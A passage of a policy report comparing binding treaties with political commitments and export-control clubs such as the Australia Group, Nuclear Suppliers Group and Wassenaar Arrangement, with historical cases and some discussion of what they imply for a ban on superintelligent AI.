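The finding on transparency seems to conflict with the game, in which a higher chance of detection did more than a legal penalty. But in the game, detection always led to a response, the end of cooperation. Human rights abuses and missed pollution targets are often already public, and exposing them further does a government little harm if nobody reacts. Downs and colleagues argue that in arms control, too, the value of seeing a violation lies almost entirely in how other states respond.

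### Binding and nonbinding rules side by side

Few studies compare binding and nonbinding agreements directly, partly because nobody has a full list of the nonbinding ones. States register their treaties with the United Nations because they cannot otherwise invoke them before its organs, but they have no such reason to register nonbinding agreements. Until 2023, American law required the State Department to report binding agreements to Congress, but not nonbinding ones. Researchers have therefore relied on a few cases, mostly environmental, where both kinds of agreement address the same problem.

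The North Sea is the best-known case. In 1987 ministers of the surrounding states declared that they would cut the nitrogen and phosphorus entering vulnerable waters by about half between 1985 and 1995. The declaration was not legally binding, but it went further than the binding rules then in force. Most of the states roughly met the target for phosphorus but missed it for nitrogen, much of which comes from farms. In 1991 the European Community followed with binding directives on waste water and on nitrates from agriculture.

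Skjærseth, Stokke and Wettestad (2006), in *Soft Law, Hard Law, and Effective Implementation of International Environmental Norms*, compared this case with efforts against air pollution and fisheries subsidies. They found that states agreed on ambitious rules more easily in soft-law institutions. They think avoiding ratification mattered less than the flexibility to choose who took part and which industries to cover. Ambitious declarations also put pressure on reluctant states when the talks turned to binding rules. States generally implemented hard law better, partly because governments prepare more thoroughly for an obligation they expect to be held to. But part of hard law's advantage came from intrusive verification and review, which states can also set up in soft-law institutions.

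A comparison that does not separate overlapping rules can easily lead researchers to credit the wrong one. The 1988 Sofia Protocol, a United Nations treaty on nitrogen oxides, is binding but weakly enforced, whereas the European Commission can take a government to court for ignoring a European Union directive. *The relative effectiveness of overlapping international institutions* uses difference-in-differences analysis, which compares the change in emissions in states under a rule with the change over the same years in states outside it. The directive reduced emissions by more than the protocol did, and the protocol's apparent effect was due to European law that covered many of the same countries. Export-control clubs are hard to assess for the same reason, since most of their members also belong to the treaties that the clubs support.

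A study that made no comparison with a treaty also suggests that nonbinding agreements can fail. In 2010 the World Health Organization adopted a voluntary code to stop rich countries from draining poorer ones of doctors and nurses. Researchers questioned officials and other informed people in four high-income countries eleven months later and again after four years. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice on the international recruitment* reports that both times most of them knew of no significant policy change that had resulted directly from the code. Interviews in four countries are thin evidence, but two rounds of them would probably have revealed a large effect.

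### Hard and soft law as rivals

The North Sea states used a nonbinding declaration to prepare the way for binding rules. Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard vs. Soft Law*, argue that this is typical only where powerful states broadly agree. Where they disagree, each promotes rules in the forum that suits it best, to weaken the rules it dislikes. A government that is sure of what it wants and has enough support will seek a new treaty. Otherwise it will usually settle for soft law.

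Their main example is the dispute between the United States and the European Union over genetically modified foods. The United States relied on the World Trade Organization's binding rules, which require governments to base food safety restrictions on science. The European Union promoted the Cartagena Protocol of 2000, a treaty that gives importing countries more room to restrict imports as a precaution. The dispute spread to the Codex Alimentarius Commission, which writes voluntary international food standards, because the trade rules treat those standards as a benchmark.

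According to Shaffer and Pollack, such rivalry makes each form lose its advantage. Once a voluntary standard can affect a lawsuit, delegates stop exchanging information freely and bargain over every word. Binding rules become less certain, because a government can cite a newer text that conflicts with them. Their evidence consists of examples, mostly from economic regulation and many involving the United States and Europe, so it does not show how often this happens. The mechanism does not depend on the subject, though. A government that disliked a ban on superintelligent AI could, without openly rejecting it, sponsor looser voluntary principles in another forum and say that its own projects complied with those. Putting the ban in a treaty would not prevent this, because the cause is the disagreement between powerful states.

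### How far the evidence carries over to a security ban

Newer research on security agreements has looked more at cooperation than at restraint. *Five Questions on Defense Cooperation Agreements* (Kinne 2025) discusses work on how the wider network of agreements affects the success of pacts for routine military cooperation. Both governments normally want this cooperation, and the temptation to cheat is small. The temptation to violate a ban on a powerful weapon or AI system may be enormous, and no statistical study covers a comparable case.

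The IMF findings are still a useful guide to the milder cases. A government that blocks foreign payments gets temporary relief from financial pressure, and can later lift the restrictions and begin to repair its reputation. For a modest prize like this, the game predicts that legal form helps a little, and an effect of 13 or 24 points fits that prediction. The studies give no information about the case with the very large prize.

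Enforcement also differs. When a government blocks payments, thousands of investors can each punish it by doing business elsewhere, which also protects their own money. A secret weapons programme may leave no trace in the market, so a few governments have to discover it and then act, usually with some harm to their own interests.

Averages are also of little use in judging a ban that one violator can destroy. By Simmons and Hopkins's lowest estimates, a country one year past its last currency restrictions has a 24 percent chance of returning to them if it has not accepted Article VIII, and an 11 percent chance if it has. That is a considerable improvement for currency policy. But if, purely for illustration, five states able to build a banned technology each ran those risks independently, the chance that at least one would break the ban within a year would be about 75 percent without a binding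 commitment and about 44 percent with one. Although legal force would have cut each state's risk by more than half, the ban would still probably fail within two years.

The small number of capable states helps a ban. Hoffman's review suggests that smaller negotiations produce more effective treaties, and in a group of five each government knows that its reaction to a breach matters. But each refusal to join matters just as much. The states around the North Sea could begin with whichever governments and industries were ready, but a ban that leaves out one capable state may persuade none of the others to stop.

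## How export-control clubs work and what they have prevented

A few suppliers can start an export-control club without waiting for every capable state, because members give up less than they would under a ban. They keep the technology but agree to require licences for exporting it and to refuse certain buyers. The four main clubs are the Australia Group for chemical and biological weapons, the Nuclear Suppliers Group for nuclear goods, the Missile Technology Control Regime for missiles and drones that could carry weapons of mass destruction, and the Wassenaar Arrangement for conventional arms and dual-use goods, which have both civil and military uses. Brockmann (2019) notes in *Challenges to Multilateral Export Controls* that all four rest on political commitments.

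### One chemical's route through a club

Dipropylamine is an industrial chemical that weapon makers can also use as a precursor, or ingredient. Brockmann and Héau report in *The multilateral export control regimes* that the members of the Australia Group agreed to add it to their list of controlled precursors at their annual meeting in Paris in June 2023.

A government that proposes such a change has to persuade every other member, because all decisions need consensus. According to Brockmann's *The Australia Group at 40* (2025), technical experts discuss new developments in one meeting, and licensing and policy officials consider proposals in another. The officials usually settle changes to the lists there, without sending them to the full annual session. Between meetings, members sometimes use a silence procedure, under which a change passes if nobody objects by a deadline.

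The Paris agreement did not itself bind companies, because each member first had to write the change into its own regulations. The United States did so in a 2024 rule, more than a year after the meeting. *Export Controls on Chemicals and Biological Agents Updated*, by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, summarises the rule.

Suppose a trading company in a country suspected of making chemical weapons orders several tonnes of a controlled chemical. The manufacturer applies for a licence, and officials consider the factors in the Australia Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015), including whether the stated use is plausible, whether the buyer has been involved in illegal purchasing, the role of brokers in the deal, and how well the receiving country controls its own exports. The guidelines call for refusal if the officials conclude that the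 chemical is meant for a weapons programme or that there is a significant risk of diversion. Other members of the group have no vote on the licence.

If the government refuses an export licence, it notifies the other members to make it harder for the buyer to place the order elsewhere. Under the no-undercut rule, a member considering an essentially identical sale must first consult the government that refused, but may then approve the sale. For a chemical, "essentially identical" means the same substance going to the same recipient. The duty to consult ends if the refusal expires or the first government withdraws it. A buyer may get round the rule by ordering through a new company, unless officials notice the connection.

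### Goods that are on no list

A published control list helps officials, but it also shows buyers which goods they can still get without restriction. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq bought dual-use equipment that the Nuclear Suppliers Group did not control and used it to make equipment that the group did control. The group responded in 1992 by adding a second list for dual-use goods, but no list can include every useful machine tool or pump.

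Catch-all controls are meant to fill this gap. They require a licence for an unlisted item if it may be intended for a weapons programme. Under the Australia Group's guidelines, an exporter needs permission if the authorities warn it that an item may be intended for such a programme. An exporter that already knows an item is intended for one must tell the authorities, who decide whether to require a licence. In June 2002 the Australia Group became the first of the four clubs to make catch-all controls compulsory for its members. The Nuclear Suppliers Group followed in 2004.

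These controls depend on what officials and exporters know and on what a government must prove. The General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office), which audits for the US Congress, examined all four clubs. Its report *Nonproliferation* (2002) found that some governments had to show that an exporter definitely knew of the weapons use, while for others, including the United States, suspicion was enough.

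Catch-all controls also cover only certain weapons. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses dual-use exports, gives an example in its *Missile Technology FAQs*, last updated before 2013. The catch-all rules do not apply to a gear-making machine ordered by a Chinese tank and cannon factory, because they cover nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and missiles, but not conventional arms. The no-undercut rule does not cover catch-all refusals, though BIS says many governments take them into account.

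### The four clubs compared

| Club | Began | Members | Main guideline | If another member has refused the sale | Treaty it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1975 | 48 states | Buyers without recognised nuclear weapons must accept inspection of all their nuclear activities | Consult first | Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| Australia Group | 1985 | 42 states and the European Union | Refuse if the item is meant for weapons or might well be diverted to them | Consult first | Biological and chemical weapons conventions |
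| Missile Technology Control Regime | 1987 | 35 states | Almost always refuse missiles and drones that can carry 500 kg for 300 km | Consult first | No general ban on missiles exists |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996 | 42 states | Avoid sales that contribute to "destabilising accumulations" | Free to approve, then tell the others | None |

Membership overlaps heavily, but some important states belong to only some of the clubs. Russia is in all except the Australia Group, and its disputes with other members have slowed the three clubs it belongs to. China is only in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which is the one club India is not in.

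The Nuclear Suppliers Group has the clearest test for buyers. Its first list covers items designed or prepared especially for nuclear use. Since 1992, members have agreed to sell these items to a state not recognised as a nuclear-weapon state only if the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can inspect all of that state's nuclear activities. Any such state that refuses full inspection excludes itself, so members do not have to name suspicious countries.

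No worldwide treaty forbids countries to own missiles, so the Missile Technology Control Regime bases its restrictions on what a weapon can do. Members apply a strong presumption of refusal to exports of any system that can carry 500 kilograms, about enough for a simple nuclear warhead, for 300 kilometres, and they rarely make exceptions. They judge less capable systems and most components case by case.

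Wassenaar members have neither an inspection test for buyers nor a firm presumption against sales. No treaty prohibits most of the weapons, computers and electronics on their lists, so governments can reasonably disagree about which buyers are dangerous. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015) state that one member's refusal "will not impose an obligation" on the others. A member that approves an essentially identical sale within three years of a refusal must report it within 60 days, so the goods may ship before the first government learns of the sale. This rule covers only items on the more sensitive lists, which GAO put at less than a quarter of the dual-use items.

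A dispute over computers shows how much discretion members have. Wassenaar's threshold for requiring an export licence was 28,000 million theoretical operations per second. In January 2002 the United States announced that companies could sell computers almost seven times as powerful to countries such as China, India and Russia without applying for a licence. Several members accused it of acting unilaterally. That September the members raised the common threshold to the American level.

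### CoCom and the common enemy

Wassenaar's predecessor, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), had the same legal form but much stronger rules. The United States and its allies used it from 1950 to 1994 to keep military and dual-use technology from the Soviet bloc. No treaty established CoCom, but its members agreed on which countries to deny and generally needed one another's unanimous consent before selling those countries an embargoed item.

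Agreement on a common enemy and the West European members' dependence on American protection and aid made this possible. Even so, some companies evaded the controls. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway secretly supplied the Soviet Union with computer-controlled milling equipment that could make quieter submarine propellers. The United States punished both companies after the sale came to light in 1987.

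After the Soviet Union collapsed, CoCom's 17 members decided in November 1993 to end it because the division between East and West was no longer a suitable basis for export controls. It closed on 31 March 1994, but the members kept applying its lists nationally while they negotiated a replacement, the Wassenaar Arrangement. Russia, Poland, Hungary, the Czech Republic and Slovakia joined the talks in September 1995, so several of CoCom's former targets helped to found Wassenaar. Wassenaar's members declared that it would not be directed against any state or group of states. According to GAO, they later tried several times to agree on a list of countries or regions of concern and failed.

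Neither CoCom nor Wassenaar was based on a treaty, so legal form cannot explain why CoCom's members accepted a veto and Wassenaar's would not accept even a duty to consult. A club formed to control technology for superintelligent AI could look like CoCom if its members agreed on whom to exclude, but CoCom was possible because the excluded states were already the members' adversaries. States that need their adversaries to show restraint would have to admit them, which would make the club more like Wassenaar.

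### How well members kept one another informed

The no-undercut rule works only if governments report their refusals promptly, and GAO found that many did not. Between 1996 and 2002 the United States refused 27 licences for items on the Australia Group's lists, for buyers in countries including China, India and Syria, and reported none of them to the group. Fifteen were for chemicals that could be used to make toxic agents. The State Department replied that it had no duty to report the refusals because the reasons for them had nothing to do with chemical or biological weapons, but the group's secretariat disagreed.

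In each club, between 45 and 65 percent of members had never reported a refusal, and three countries had sent 66 percent of the 951 notices. Some of the governments that reported no refusals probably had none to report, because their companies made few controlled goods. But officials in Australia, France and Japan sometimes discouraged companies from applying for licenses they expected to refuse. Governments did not send notices of these informal refusals, so other members did not learn that a suspicious buyer wanted the item.

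Many notices also came late. Wassenaar was the only club with deadlines, and by GAO's count its members met them about 36 percent of the time. Wassenaar's secretariat objected that the records were still incomplete. The chair of one club told GAO that even a month's delay gave a buyer more than enough time to find another source. At the time, the Missile Technology Control Regime distributed notices monthly, on paper.

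Nobody could check whether members were undercutting one another, because that required comparing the exports some members refused with those others approved. Members of three of the clubs did not report approvals to one another at all. Wassenaar members reported some, but only every six months and in totals too general to match with individual refusals. In 2002 the United States proposed that members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group start reporting approvals, but other members worried about revealing commercial secrets. One State Department official said the information was unnecessary because members policed themselves and relied on trust.

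Argentina, Belarus and Russia had also joined at least one club before they had effective controls of their own. Argentina became a founding member of Wassenaar in 1996, but its controls on dual-use exports took effect only in June 2000. Some officials defended such admissions by arguing that a government was easier to influence inside a club than outside.

The State Department said the audit had found no shortcomings that mattered for proliferation, but GAO pointed to a Russian shipment of nuclear fuel to India, discussed below. GAO's figures are now more than twenty years old, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much has improved because members still keep their refusals and risk assessments confidential.

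### Chemical weapons and missiles

All the clubs except Wassenaar began after suppliers discovered that they had helped a weapons programme. In 1984 a United Nations investigation found that Iraq had made the chemical weapons it was using against Iran with ingredients and equipment from several Western countries. Fifteen states and the European Commission formed the Australia Group the next year. Iraq continued its chemical attacks until the war ended in 1988 and still found suppliers. In 2005 a Dutch court convicted the trader Frans van Anraat of complicity in war crimes for selling Iraq a main ingredient of mustard gas.

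The group also failed to stop Libya's programme. In the 1980s the West German company Imhausen-Chemie secretly helped Libya build a chemical weapons plant at Rabta, although West Germany was a member. The scandal led to much stricter controls, but too late to prevent production. When Libya joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2004, it declared more than 20 tonnes of mustard gas.

The Missile Technology Control Regime had a clearer success with the Condor II, a ballistic missile that Argentina, Egypt and Iraq were developing in the 1980s with help from European companies. They wanted it to carry about 500 kilograms roughly 1,000 kilometres. After the seven largest Western economies founded the regime in 1987, suppliers became harder to find. In 1988 American authorities caught a group trying to smuggle missile materials from the United States to Egypt, which then withdrew from the project.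 Argentina cancelled it in the early 1990s and joined the regime in 1993.

GAO reported that American officials believed the regime had helped end sensitive missile programmes in Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, South Africa and Taiwan. But the regime was not the only cause. Washington also put direct pressure on Argentina, whose president, Carlos Menem, wanted American goodwill and economic support. Shortages of parts made Argentina's missile more expensive and slower to build, which probably made it easier to give up.

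### Nuclear sales inside and outside the rules

The Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan exposed the limits of a suppliers' club. In the 1970s he took designs for uranium-enrichment centrifuges from the Netherlands, where he had worked for a contractor to a European enrichment company. Pakistan then bought equipment for its own plant from Western companies, often as separate parts that did not require an export licence. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group gradually tightened their controls, but Pakistan still tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

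From the late 1980s Khan's network sold centrifuge technology to Iran, and later to North Korea and Libya. It had parts made in Malaysia and shipped goods through Dubai, both outside the group, but some of its suppliers were businessmen in Switzerland, Germany, Turkey and South Africa, which were members. The network collapsed after Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya in October 2003. Intelligence agencies had been following the network for years, so the group's procedures were not the main reason for its collapse.

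A year earlier, GAO had warned of "secondary proliferation", in which countries that once bought weapons technology begin to sell it. North Korea was already exporting missiles and parts, and GAO cited a CIA report that listed Pakistan, India and Iran as other possible sellers. As more outsiders learn to make an item, club members control a smaller share of the supply. The clubs can admit the new suppliers, but those countries may not share the existing members' aims.

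Members have also broken the rules. In December 2000 Russia was preparing to send fuel to the Tarapur reactors in India, which had a nuclear weapons programme and did not accept inspection of all its facilities. At a special meeting, 32 of the Nuclear Suppliers Group's 34 members declared that the shipment would be inconsistent with Russia's commitments. Russia claimed a safety exception and delivered the fuel the next month. Several governments and the European Union protested, which was the strongest penalty the clubs offered. According to the Arms Control Association, a research group in Washington, officials estimated that there were about 100 diplomatic protests in 2001 over missile exports alone.

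In 2008 the United States won India an exemption from the rule that Russia had broken. In return, India had agreed to separate its civilian and military nuclear facilities, accept IAEA inspection of the civilian ones and continue its moratorium on nuclear tests. Members may now sell India nuclear goods for the inspected facilities. The IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), which reproduces the group's account, lists these commitments and says that members have since reported their sales to India as the exemption requires. Critics objected that imported fuel for power stations would free India's own uranium for weapons. They also saw the exemption as a reward for the country whose 1974 test had led suppliers to form the group.

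China has sold reactors to Pakistan, another nuclear-armed state that does not accept full inspection, without asking for an exception. When China joined the group in 2004, it had already built one reactor at Chashma and signed a contract for a second, which members generally accepted it could honour. It then agreed to build two more there, arguing that its earlier agreement with Pakistan covered them. The United States disagreed, but China could block any collective decision against itself, and the reactors started up in 2016 and 2017. Two much larger Chinese reactors in Karachi followed in 2021 and 2022, and work on another at Chashma began at the end of 2024. The IAEA inspects all of them, so the sales do not directly supply Pakistan's weapons programme, but they defeat a rule meant to make nuclear trade conditional on full inspection.

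These cases show a weakness that better information would not fix. Everybody knew about the Russian fuel and the Chinese reactors, but the other members had no response that they were willing to use and that would have harmed the seller more than the sale benefited it.

### The spyware controls of 2013

Wassenaar's clearest attempt to control a new technology involved surveillance software. After the Arab Spring, investigators and journalists revealed that European companies had supplied governments with tools to spy on dissidents. In 2013 Wassenaar's members added to their control list systems for monitoring internet traffic and items related to "intrusion software", which breaks into phones and computers.

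*Regulating Commercial Spyware Through Export Controls* (Korzak, 2025) compares how the European Union and the United States responded to the Wassenaar controls. The European Union adopted them fairly quickly. In the United States, security researchers and software companies protested that the proposed rule would also restrict the tools they used to find and repair flaws. The government shelved the rule in 2015, returned to Wassenaar to negotiate exemptions and implemented the controls in 2021. For most of that time, a tool that needed a licence in Europe did not necessarily need one in the United States.

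The Wassenaar controls did not stop the spyware trade. Israel, a major producer, is not a member. Its laws generally follow Wassenaar's lists but are less strict on intrusion software. Companies can also move offices to countries with looser rules. In 2021 reporters revealed that Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group, was widely used. Some of the customers were governments in the European Union, which had supported the controls most strongly. European export licences covered what European companies sold abroad, so they could not prevent those governments from buying Israeli spyware.

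### Delay and prevention

As with treaties, nobody can observe the alternative, which here is how far the technology would have spread without the clubs. The Arms Control Association's *GAO Says Multilateral Export Control Regimes Too Weak* quotes an American official who says only that past experience shows the clubs to be "better than nothing". Much of the favourable evidence also comes from officials who helped to run them.

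There is stronger evidence that the clubs delayed weapons programmes. Controls forced buyers to build complicated purchasing networks and settle for older, less efficient technology. Experts told GAO that the missile programmes of India, Iran, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan might have been further along without the clubs. All five countries now have ballistic missiles, and North Korea has tested some that could reach the United States. In countries that ended their programmes, the government had usually decided that the weapon was no longer worth pursuing. Argentina and Brazil gave up uninspected nuclear work partly because they gained more access to civilian nuclear cooperation in return. A club can make a weapon harder to acquire and offer trade to governments that give it up, but it cannot make a determined government stop.

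Delay can still matter a great deal if other states use the extra time. A secret project with an 11 percent chance of discovery each year, as in the earlier example, would escape notice about 56 percent of the time over five years, but only about 31 percent of the time if export controls stretched it to ten. Failed purchases also leave traces, which may raise the yearly chance of discovery. Officials showed GAO how they could search the Nuclear Suppliers Group's electronic records for countries that were approaching one member after another. Libya began looking for nuclear weapons technology in the 1970s and still had no working enrichment plant in 2003, when it gave up the programme under diplomatic pressure. The delay left time for the interception and the negotiations that ended the programme.

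The delay from export controls is less useful when the technology can be copied. A government that has obtained one good design no longer needs the supplier, as Pakistan showed with centrifuges. Controls work longest where each new weapon or facility needs a steady supply of something that only a few countries can make.

### What members may build

Even perfect export controls would leave a club's members free to develop the technology themselves. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology* (2023) tell members not to supply items for nuclear explosives in a "non-nuclear-weapon state". They do not tell the five recognised nuclear powers, which all belong to the group, to stop making such explosives. The American catch-all rules on missiles explicitly exempt the nuclear forces of NATO's nuclear powers.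 Wassenaar covers only transfers, so members may develop, produce, possess and use everything on its lists.

Joining a club can even help a state build more capable weapons. India and Russia had kept the range of BrahMos, the cruise missile they produce together, just under the Missile Technology Control Regime's limit of 300 kilometres. India joined the regime in June 2016, and later that year the two governments agreed to extend the missile's range. Membership made it easier for India to receive technology that Russia was supposed to withhold from non-members.

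The Australia Group is the exception among export-control clubs because a state must be a party to the biological and chemical weapons conventions before it can join. Its members have therefore given up the weapons whose ingredients they control. That obligation comes from the conventions, and the group helps enforce it against others.

A suppliers' club would leave the same gap in a ban on superintelligent AI. The most advanced chips, and the equipment for making them, come from the country where the leading AI companies are based and from its close allies. Those countries could slow down everyone else while the projects closest to success continued. Controls adopted by a few allied governments outside the clubs have the same limit. To stop the leading projects, the members would need to make a separate promise about their own development.

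### The complaint of discrimination

Outsiders have long objected that the clubs let a small group of mostly rich states decide what everyone else may buy. The members choose one another and meet in private. During the negotiation of the Chemical Weapons Convention, non-aligned countries argued that the treaty's provisions on economic development would make the Australia Group's trade barriers unacceptable. The same dispute arose over biology after the group added biological weapons to its control lists in 1991.

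China has recently led the criticism, although it belongs to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In 2021, 2022 and 2024, the United Nations General Assembly adopted Chinese resolutions calling for international cooperation on the peaceful uses of technology. Many governments saw them as attacks on the clubs. Brockmann thinks they attracted wide support because they also appealed to older grievances about sanctions and refused licences. All Australia Group members voted against them or abstained.

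The members reply that the treaties require them to control exports. Parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the two weapons conventions have promised not to help others obtain the prohibited weapons, and a government cannot keep this promise without export controls. Since 2004, Security Council Resolution 1540 has legally required every state to have such controls. The Nuclear Suppliers Group adds, in an account circulated by the IAEA, that its members have refused listed items to few of the Non-Proliferation Treaty's parties. Almost all refusals concerned countries with uninspected nuclear programmes. The clubs publish their lists, and any state may adopt them without joining. The Australia Group (2007) also said its members were committed to expanding peaceful trade in chemical and biological items.

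This is a good answer to the charge that the clubs mainly protect their members' industries. It is a less convincing count of lost sales, since GAO found that officials in some countries discouraged applications they expected to refuse. The Nuclear Suppliers Group also damaged its own case in 2008, when it exempted India from its condition that new buyers accept full inspection and make a legally binding promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. The parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, most of them outside the group, had endorsed that condition in 1995. States that had given up nuclear weapons in return for access to civilian technology saw a nuclear-armed state get the same access.

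The dispute matters in practice because the clubs need the cooperation of countries such as Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates, through which the Khan network worked. Many nonmembers have based their national controls on the clubs' lists, often with training and money from the European Union or the United States. Far fewer will endorse the clubs openly. By 2025 six nonmembers had formally declared that they would follow the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines, and four had done so for the Missile Technology Control Regime. Only Kazakhstan had done so for the Australia Group, and Kazakhstan voted for all three of China's resolutions.

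## How quickly each kind of arrangement can be made and changed

Export-control clubs can change their lists without parliamentary approval, which is one reason governments like political commitments. Lipson and others expect informal agreements to be quicker to conclude than treaties and easier to revise. Informal agreements are usually quicker to conclude, but how easily members can revise them depends mostly on who can block a change, and changes to some treaties are harder to block than changes to some clubs' lists.

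### From negotiation to effect

Normally, negotiators agree on a treaty's text, governments sign it, each state ratifies it after completing its own approval procedure, and the treaty enters into force once enough states have ratified. The drafters decide how many are enough, and for the Chemical Weapons Convention the number was 65. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty needs ratification by all 44 states named in its text, and nine have not ratified. It was still not in force on 1 January 2026, more than 29 years after it opened for signature (SIPRI, 2026).

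In the United States, a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, and the Senate has no deadline for voting. It approved the 1963 test ban seven weeks after signature, by 80 votes to 19. In 1999 it rejected the comprehensive test ban, with only 48 senators in favour. A president can avoid the two-thirds vote with an executive agreement, which is just as binding under international law but rests on ordinary majorities in Congress or on the president's own authority. For arms control, a 1961 law largely prevents presidents from relying on their own authority, because it forbids them to accept militarily significant limits on American forces or armaments without a treaty or an act of Congress.

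A political commitment doesn't need such approval, but Congress can still interfere. In 2015 it passed a law giving itself time to review the nonbinding Iran nuclear deal and vote against it.

| Arrangement | Form | Time to agree | Time from agreement to effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 test ban | Treaty | Almost 5 years | 11 weeks |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Treaty | About 12 years | More than 4 years |
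| Comprehensive test ban | Treaty | Under 3 years | Still not in force |
| 1972 SALT interim agreement | Executive agreement approved by Congress | 2½ years | 4 months |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | Political commitment | 2 years | 7 months |
| 2023 understanding on chipmaking equipment | Political commitment | Under 4 months | 6 to 20 months |

How long talks last seems to depend more on how far the parties disagree than on the form of agreement they choose. Wassenaar's founders were mostly allies who already shared a control list, yet they took from November 1993 to December 1995 to agree on the new organisation, according to *Wassenaar Arrangement*, a profile by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit. The final talks on the 1963 test ban treaty took ten days, after the two sides had argued about inspections for years. They reached agreement by leaving out underground tests,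 which were the hardest to verify.

Legal form affects speed more after states have agreed on a text than before. Even then, a political commitment may not take effect immediately, because its members often have to write it into their own regulations. States can also apply a treaty before it enters into force, because the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows provisional application. In September 2013, for example, Syria agreed to apply the Chemical Weapons Convention a month before it was legally required to.

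### Radioactive waste at sea

States have used both a binding and a nonbinding arrangement to deal with the dumping of radioactive waste. The London Convention, a 1972 treaty on dumping at sea, prohibited dumping high-level waste such as spent reactor fuel, but let governments issue permits for less radioactive waste. In 1983 the Pacific island states of Nauru and Kiribati proposed a complete ban. *Russian Dumping of Radioactive Wastes in the Sea of Japan* (McCullagh 1996) lists Britain, Belgium, France, Japan, Switzerland and the United States as opponents. The parties to the convention put off a decision on the ban and adopted a nonbinding resolution calling on everyone to suspend dumping while experts reviewed its safety.

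The resolution calling for a moratorium on dumping nuclear waste at sea took a single meeting and had no legal force. In April 1983 a British minister told Parliament that "no such moratorium is in force" (Hansard, 1983). Britain nevertheless dumped no waste after that year, as a later minister confirmed in Hansard's *Nuclear waste dumping at sea*. British transport unions also contributed by refusing to handle the waste that summer. Dumping in the northeast Atlantic had peaked just before the moratorium, and it then ended.

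The Soviet Union joined the convention in 1976 but continued dumping radioactive waste in the Arctic and the Pacific without telling the other parties. Sjoblom and Linsley (1994) report in *Sea disposal of radioactive wastes* that this included high-level waste, which the treaty had always prohibited. In 1981 the Soviet Union sank a submarine whose two reactors still contained fuel. When the Russian government disclosed these operations in 1993, it estimated the total radioactivity of the dumped waste at 2.5 million curies, almost twice what other countries were thought to have dumped since 1946. That October, the Russian navy dumped 900 tons of low-level liquid waste into the Sea of Japan.

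The evidence on safety had hardly changed in ten years. In 1985, experts reported that they had found no technical reason to treat sea dumping differently from other disposal methods. But after the Russian dumping, Japan and the United States stopped opposing a ban. On 12 November 1993, 37 states voted for the ban and none against, while Belgium, Britain, China, France and Russia abstained, according to the Los Angeles Times' *37 Nations Vote to Ban Dumping of Nuclear Waste in Oceans*.

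The ban became binding just 100 days after the vote because the parties had put it in an annex to the convention. A change to an annex binds every party that does not object within that time, without ratification. Russia objected two days before the deadline and so kept its legal right to dump low-level waste. In early 1994 it still insisted that it needed to continue dumping until 1996, according to the Indian magazine Down To Earth. Yet the IAEA's official inventory describes sea disposal as a practice that ended in 1993. Japan later helped pay for a plant to treat the navy's liquid waste, and Russia accepted the ban in 2005.

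The legal procedure took little more than three months, so the decade between the moratorium and the ban reflects disagreement among the parties. Whether a rule was binding is also a poor guide to which countries stopped dumping. The Soviet Union ignored both the moratorium and the binding rule on high-level waste. Britain followed a resolution that its own minister had dismissed, and Russia stopped dumping after exempting itself from the ban.

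### Treaties that change without ratification

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, goes further than the London Convention because parties cannot opt out of certain changes. They can adjust the limits on any chemical the treaty already covers by consensus or, if that fails, by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both the developed and the developing countries present. The new limit binds every party, including any that voted against it, six months after official notification. The original treaty required a 50 percent cut in chlorofluorocarbons, the main ozone-destroying chemicals, by 1999. Adjustments in 1990 and 1992 turned this into an almost complete phase-out in developed countries by 1996.

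Adding a new chemical is slower because it requires an amendment that each state must ratify. The parties agreed in October 2016 to add hydrofluorocarbons, which are powerful greenhouse gases, but the United States did not ratify that amendment until 2022.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar shortcut for changing its schedules, the lists of chemicals that governments must declare and open to inspection. In March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, with a Novichok nerve agent. Britain blamed Russia. The convention prohibits the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, but its schedules did not list Novichok agents. That October, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two groups of them.

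Under the shortcut, the convention's executive council of 41 states considers a proposal. If it recommends the change and no party objects within 90 days, the change is approved. An objection sends it to a conference of all parties, which can decide by a two-thirds vote if it cannot reach consensus. Russia objected and proposed additions of its own. In November 2019 the conference adopted both proposals by consensus, and they bound every party from June 2020, 20 months after the first proposal. Russia could delay the change and bargain over it but could not defeat it alone, which probably made a compromise more attractive.

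The shortcut covers only technical changes. Amending the main text of the convention requires a special conference, where a single negative vote defeats the proposal, and then ratification. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has no shortcut, and its parties have never amended it. An amendment needs the votes of a majority of the parties, including all five recognised nuclear powers and every party on the IAEA's board, and then ratification.

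### The Russian veto

The clubs decide by consensus, so every member has a veto. Russia has used its veto in all three clubs it belongs to since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. SIPRI reports that Wassenaar has failed to adopt several major proposals since then. It also reports that members have discussed controls on quantum computers, semiconductors and additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing), and that some members later adopted these controls outside the club.

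The rule also protects the member that is blocking, because the others cannot expel Russia or introduce majority voting unless Russia agrees. The trade publication WorldECR reported in *US, allies explore Russia's exclusion from Wassenaar export control regime* (2024) that by late 2024 the United States and its allies were considering a "Wassenaar minus one" without Russia. SIPRI finds that such proposals have gained little support, partly because the clubs are still useful.

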